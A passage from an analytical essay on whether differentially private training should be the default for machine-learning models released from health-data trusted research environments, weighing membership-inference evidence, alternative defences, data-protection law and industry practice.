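A recent experiment gives some support to this. *DIME* (2026) introduces a new membership attack on diffusion models, which generate images, and tests it on models trained with DP-SGD, a method ten years older. The models were trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. Without DP-SGD, the new attack and four others found between 10.2% and 22.4% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 or 10, none of them found more than 1.8%. However, the attacks may have failed because the noise kept the models from learning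 much from so few photographs.

Making differential privacy the default also protects people whom tests miss when they average over everyone in the training data. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr illustrate this with an invented defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 if she isn't, and reveals nothing about anybody else. With 10,000 people in the data, even a perfect attack finds only one of them, or 0.01%, so the average shows almost no leakage even though the same person is exposed every time. Differential privacy rules this defence out at any finite ε (and any δ below 1).

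A private default would also protect patients where nobody on the staff can run attack tests and interpret the results. DARE UK suggested in its consultation draft that this work would take training at about master's level, and Preen and Smith cite a study of UK TREs that found a shortage of both knowledge and tools for checking machine-learning models. But private training takes expertise as well. GRAIMATTER's own sample file set a minimum ε where it needed a maximum, and a TRE without specialists might not have noticed.

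### GRAIMATTER's reservations

The paper that says "this should always be used" also warns that the noise needed for acceptable privacy usually reduces accuracy too much, especially in medicine. It tells TREs that differential privacy is no substitute for limiting overfitting or for testing the finished model with attacks. This is good advice, especially at a large ε, where the formal bound on membership inference rules out very little.

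The accuracy objection is hard to dismiss because lower accuracy harms different people from those whom private training protects. Suppose a hospital uses its readmission model for 50,000 discharges a year, and private training lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The model will make 1,000 more wrong predictions a year, and some of those patients will go home without the follow-up they needed. Private training protects the patients in the training data, a handful of whom an attack might otherwise expose. DARE UK listed a version of this trade-off for discussion with members of the public, asking whether it is acceptable to risk disclosing one person's data while benefiting 99 others.

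Whether differential privacy should be the default depends partly on how likely an attack is, and nobody has good figures for that. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* describes a PubMed search in September 2024 for work on disclosure from trusted research environments (TREs). Only one of the 287 results directly addressed the risk of data leaving a TRE, and no systematic review had measured that risk. Jefferson and colleagues note that attacking a model takes some effort, unlike reading the files on a lost laptop. This is a reason to worry less about a large neural network than about a kernel SVM, which stores some of its training records in the model, where they can be read with little effort.

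### Where the recommendations conflict

Most of the tension between "always" and the reservations disappears because the sentence with "always" is advice to programmers who write safe wrappers about which optimiser the software should choose. Researchers may override the wrapper's choices, and the wrapper reports the change to TRE staff. On this reading, a project starts with private training, the researcher also limits overfitting, and staff test the trained model by attacking it. Anyone who leaves out the noise has to explain why.

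DARE UK tells TREs not to release a non-private model where a private version is available, but elsewhere in the same document it offers regularisation and dropout as an alternative to private training. Because a private optimiser is available for nearly every neural network, the first recommendation would block the release of almost any network trained with dropout instead, however well it withstood attacks, while the second could allow it. A TRE that adopts both will have to decide which takes precedence.

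The rule also covers more than the team probably intended. Differentially private logistic regression has existed since at least 2009, so "always", read literally, includes logistic regression. Yet Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GRAIMATTER, list it among the "safe statistics" that TREs release with minimal checks (*Machine learning models in trusted research environments*). They argue that regression coefficients summarise everyone in the data and, in practice, don't reveal individual records.

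An attacker who knows every other patient's record could recover the missing one, but trusted research environments still release these models because hardly anyone knows that much. It is difficult to see why the same attacker should be reason enough to require differential privacy for a small neural network trained on the same table.

A model with twenty coefficients has much less room for details about one person than a large network does. That difference would justify making differentially private training the default for large models, but not for every model that has a private version.

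### Five defences compared with DP-SGD

Researchers have proposed many defences that have no privacy guarantee but are meant to give better accuracy than DP-SGD. Aerni and colleagues tested five of them on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and looked at the most exposed images instead of the average across all images.

They first measured how far the two can differ. Using 20,000 ordinary networks, each trained on a random half of the images, they calculated how often the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) correctly identified each image as training data at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The attack found 4% of members across the whole collection, but succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land. In hospital data, the nearest equivalents would be records with coding errors and patients like Jane.

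Training 20,000 networks for every test is impractical, so the team created 500 canaries, which are planted records that imitate the most exposed ones. For each defence, they trained 64 networks, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. They also adapted the attacks and the canaries to each defence. The table shows the results at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Defence | How it works | Canaries | Members found |
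|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Discourages confident predictions and randomises the confidences that users see | Mislabelled images | About 30% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling below a set level | Mislabelled images | About 70% |
| SELENA | Trains a final model on the predictions of models that had not seen the image in question | Mislabelled images with a duplicate | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | Trains a final model only on synthetic images | Mislabelled images | 72.2% |
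| Self-supervised learning | Learns features without labels, then fits a simple classifier | Images from another collection | Up to 65% |

Aerni and colleagues then tuned DP-SGD to reach at least 88% accuracy, the minimum they had set for the other defences. The attack found about a tenth as many canaries as it did against HAMP, the best of the five other defences. A second version of DP-SGD reached 91% accuracy, and defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

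These results support using the private optimiser, but they don't support relying on its guarantee. The 88% version had an ε above 3,000 and the 91% version had one above 100 million, which are too high to give a meaningful bound. Clipping and a little noise evidently hide unusual records well in practice. A TRE could therefore use DP-SGD with very little noise when more would make a project's model too inaccurate, which would partly reconcile "always" with the worry about accuracy. But the TRE would lose the main argument for a default, because the evidence of safety would again come from testing known attacks. A constraints file with a maximum ε of 10 would reject both versions.

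The comparison has other limits. It used one collection of photographs and didn't include plain dropout or duplicate removal. Two of the defences also reached 92% to 93% accuracy, slightly higher than the best DP-SGD model. When the team pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it no longer gave reasonable protection either.

*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts the criticism that earlier tests overlooked the most exposed records, and explores protecting those records in particular. However, removing the most exposed records can leave others more exposed than before, which is known as the "privacy onion" effect. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) looks for this effect in a defence that combines filtering records with DP-SGD at ε = 10. Across 1,000 models trained on handwritten digits, no remaining image was nearly as exposed as the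 planted canary had been. This is reassuring for the combination, but provides little evidence about filtering without DP-SGD.

By contrast, Jebreel and Sánchez found that ordinary measures against overfitting weaken LiRA considerably. The two findings are compatible if those measures protect most records but leave a few outliers exposed. Planting mislabelled canaries in their well-regularised models would test this directly.

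### Regularisation and dropout

Dropout switches off random units at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Like regularisation, it makes a model less likely to fit individual records, and both often make the model more accurate on new patients. They add very little work or computation, so every project should use them where they suit the model.

DARE UK suggested that methods that limit overfitting may offer a better balance of accuracy and privacy than differential privacy. Its evidence came from experiments in federated learning, in which several sites train one model without pooling their data. The same balance may not hold for everyone in the data. RelaxLoss also limits overfitting, but the attack still found about 70% of the mislabelled images.

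Regularisation also doesn't remove training rows that a model stores by design. A kernel SVM needs its support vectors whatever the settings, so always using differential privacy is much easier to defend for SVMs than for neural networks. Random Fourier features without the noise that differential privacy adds are a compromise. They remove the stored rows but put no limit on what an attacker can infer from the weights.

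### Removing duplicates

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that language models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing copies can therefore prevent much verbatim leakage from web pages or clinical letters that staff have pasted from one file to another, and it takes little computation.

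Deduplication doesn't protect an unusual record that appears only once, and near-duplicates are difficult to find. SELENA protects each image by never using a model trained on it, but a model trained on a similar image can still leak information about it. An attack on SELENA identified 13.8% of mislabelled images that had no duplicate in the data, and 52.7% of those that might have had one. A patient's repeated admissions could undermine a defence in the same way, and a hospital can't simply delete them.

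### Aggregated and synthetic data

A researcher can also change the data instead of the training. For example, they can group values into bands until at least k patients share each combination, which is called k-anonymity. Even a kernel SVM then stores only rows that fit several people. DARE UK considers this safe where it is possible, but unlikely to be practical in many cases.

Twenty yes-or-no columns have about a million possible combinations. If the columns were independent and evenly split, 99% of 10,000 patients would have a unique combination, and k-anonymity would require discarding most of the columns to make the patients alike. Correlations between real columns reduce the problem, but health tables often have more than twenty columns. K-anonymity also doesn't hide a fact that everyone in a group of matching records shares. If all five patients in a group have HIV, anyone who can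 place Jane in that group learns her diagnosis.

Another option is to train the model on synthetic patient records. This prevents direct copying of real records only if the generator hasn't copied them itself, as an overfitted generator does. DARE UK therefore wants trusted research environments to treat synthetic data as personal data, and to release a generator only if it was trained with differential privacy. The protection then still comes from differential privacy, but the noise is added when training the generator rather than the model.

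Inspecting synthetic records does not show whether they leak personal data. In the comparison of five defences, data-free distillation was the second worst at protecting mislabelled photographs, even though it seemed the most private by the average test and its final model was never trained on a real photograph.

### Limiting queries

A TRE can also keep the model on its own server and let outsiders submit cases and receive predictions, so that nobody outside can read the support vectors or weights. The TRE can restrict access to, say, hospitals in one health service, log every query, and shut the service down if something goes wrong. The model keeps its full accuracy, which makes this the most attractive alternative for a study with too few patients for private training.

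The predictions can still leak personal data. In DARE UK's example, an attacker needed only 24 queries to infer the Member of Parliament's weight and blood pressure groups. A limit of 100 queries a day wouldn't have stopped this, although someone checking a log might have noticed 24 queries in a row about nearly identical patients. GRAIMATTER's final recommendations are too generous in treating the answers from such a service as anonymous even if the model isn't.

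Hiding a model's confidence protects training data less than a standard test suggests. The HAMP defence randomises the model's confidences and keeps only the order of the predicted classes, and the standard LiRA attack identified just 2.1% of training-set members in an average test. Aerni and colleagues nearly tripled the attack's success by submitting 18 slightly altered copies of each image and recording only whether the model classified each one correctly.

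Someone also has to pay to run a query service for years. Other researchers can't inspect the model, which defeats part of the purpose of releasing it.

### Attack tests before release

Attack tests can catch problems that no other control would reveal, including faulty code in a private optimiser. An unsuccessful attack shows much less. Brännvall and colleagues compare attack tests to laboratory tests, which have a detection limit. If an attack wrongly flags one record in a thousand, it will flag about ten of 10,000 training records by chance. If the model also exposes five patients, the total rises to about fifteen, but chance alone produces fifteen or more flags about 8% of the time, so TRE staff couldn't tell from this result that anything was wrong.

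They recommend validating each test on models with known leakage, and reporting its detection limit, bias and uncertainty with the result. Planted canaries are a practical way to do this. Training 64 copies of a small model on hospital data is often feasible, though it would not be for a large language model.

Testing also reduces accuracy. DARE UK asks TREs to withhold some patients' records from researchers, because an attack needs records the model has never seen. In a dataset of 500 patients, withholding 100 leaves a fifth less data for training.

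### Text about one person by many authors

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that differential privacy's guarantee is hard to apply to text because it needs a clear boundary around each person's data, which ordinary language doesn't provide. People write about each other. A secret can appear in many documents by many authors, in different words each time, and no software can reliably find every mention.

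Suppose a hospital trains a language model on clinical notes, with the patient as the privacy unit. The software groups notes by patient number and clips each patient's total gradient. Jane's cancer is recorded in her own file and in her husband's, where his doctor wrote that he sleeps badly because of his wife's diagnosis. Her brother's and her daughter's files mention it under family history. Removing Jane's file leaves the other three. With ε = 2 for each patient, the bound for all four files together has an ε of 8, and the limit on the probability ratio rises from 7.4 to almost 3,000. The hospital can't calculate this figure without knowing how many files mention her cancer.

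Staff have even less protection, because a guarantee for individual patients gives practically none to a consultant whose name is in 5,000 patients' files. It is also unclear which unit to protect when several organisations train a model together. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as an open question, as the sensitive fact may be what one hospital contributed.

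Brown and colleagues add that privacy depends on context. A sentence that is harmless between a patient and her doctor can be a serious breach elsewhere, but differential privacy limits each record's influence regardless of context. They conclude that developers should train language models on text that people meant to make public. Clinical notes don't meet that standard, so a TRE that trains a model on them has a strong reason to keep it behind a query service, even after differentially private training.

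The objection is much weaker for tables. In a readmissions table, nearly everything about Jane is in rows with her patient number. For text, an imperfect unit means that the stated ε covers less than a reader would assume, but private training can still be useful, as the absence of detectable memorisation in VaultGemma suggests.

### What the law requires

Neither EU nor UK data protection law requires differential privacy. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires "data protection by design and by default". Organisations must choose suitable safeguards in view of the available technology, its cost and the risk to people. By default, they may process only the personal data they need for each purpose, and may not make it available to an unlimited number of people without the individual's involvement. Article 25 doesn't prescribe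 a training method, but a trusted research environment (TRE) would find it hard to defend publishing a model that contained rows of patient data.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so much depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting anyone's data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The Board gives differential privacy as an example of a protective technique, but looks at the whole case, including measures against overfitting and the results of attacks. It cautions that passing a test against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks" (quoted by Brännvall and colleagues).

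The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) went into more detail in July 2026. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data web scraping and blockchain*. In one of the tests, an assessor can check whether an inference about John Smith relies on his data by comparing the output from the full dataset with the output after removing him. If the inference works equally well both ways, it comes from the population at large. Differential privacy limits exactly this difference between the two outputs.

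The draft's test doesn't match differential privacy perfectly. The assessor has to remove all the data relating to John Smith, so a guarantee that covers only single admissions is too narrow. For text, that data would include what other people's files say about him. The draft also gives no value of ε at which the remaining risk becomes insignificant. And it allows data without noise to be anonymous, since one of its examples is the statement "Green is a popular colour".

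The Board's documents don't bind UK organisations, but the UK approach is similar. The Information Commissioner's Office's 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies presents differential privacy as one option among several. The test in its 2025 guidance on anonymisation is whether a "motivated intruder", a determined person without specialist skills, could identify someone. This intruder is far weaker than the attacker assumed in the definition of differential privacy. A TRE could therefore meet the UK standard without differentially private training, though it would need other evidence.

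### Controls graded by risk

Members of the GRAIMATTER team have since moved towards choosing controls case by case. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework of 28 statements covering a project from design to release. The framework assigns each statement to a role, such as researcher or TRE operator, and marks it "Must", "Should" or "Could". It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Differential privacy appears as an example of a privacy-enhancing technique, alongside restricted queries, licences and attack tests.

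Other recent proposals take the same view. *From Static Records to Virtual Digital Patients*, on the governance of health data, recommends choosing privacy controls to suit the expected threats and describes them as "neither equivalent nor universally mandatory". *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* proposes a certificate for each release that lists the model version, the tier, the tests and an expiry date. An expiry date makes sense for evidence from attacks, which goes out of date as attacks improve, but a correct ε remains valid.

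Grading by risk deals well with the accuracy objection. A model of readmissions across a whole region, where being in the data reveals little, doesn't need as much noise as a model trained only on patients at an HIV clinic. But someone has to estimate the likelihood of an attack, which differential privacy was meant to avoid, and there is hardly any evidence to base the estimate on. A TRE could reduce the problem by deciding when to require private training solely on how severe the harm from a leak would be, since it usually knows how sensitive its data are even if it knows nothing about future attackers.

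### Private training in production

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the clearest example of differentially private training used as a default. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) announced that all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had formal privacy guarantees, and that all future Gboard neural language models would need one to launch. By early 2024, Google had launched more than thirty of these models, with ε between about 1 and 14.

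In a system Apple described in 2025, differential privacy protects the statistics the company collects, so the training itself can be ordinary. Phones compare synthetic emails with real ones on the device and report, with noise added, which synthetic ones match most closely. Apple uses the totals to improve its synthetic data.

Both companies can draw on millions of devices, and Google could make private training compulsory because its models remained good enough to launch. A TRE with records from a few thousand patients falls far short of the numbers that made Google's rule practical.
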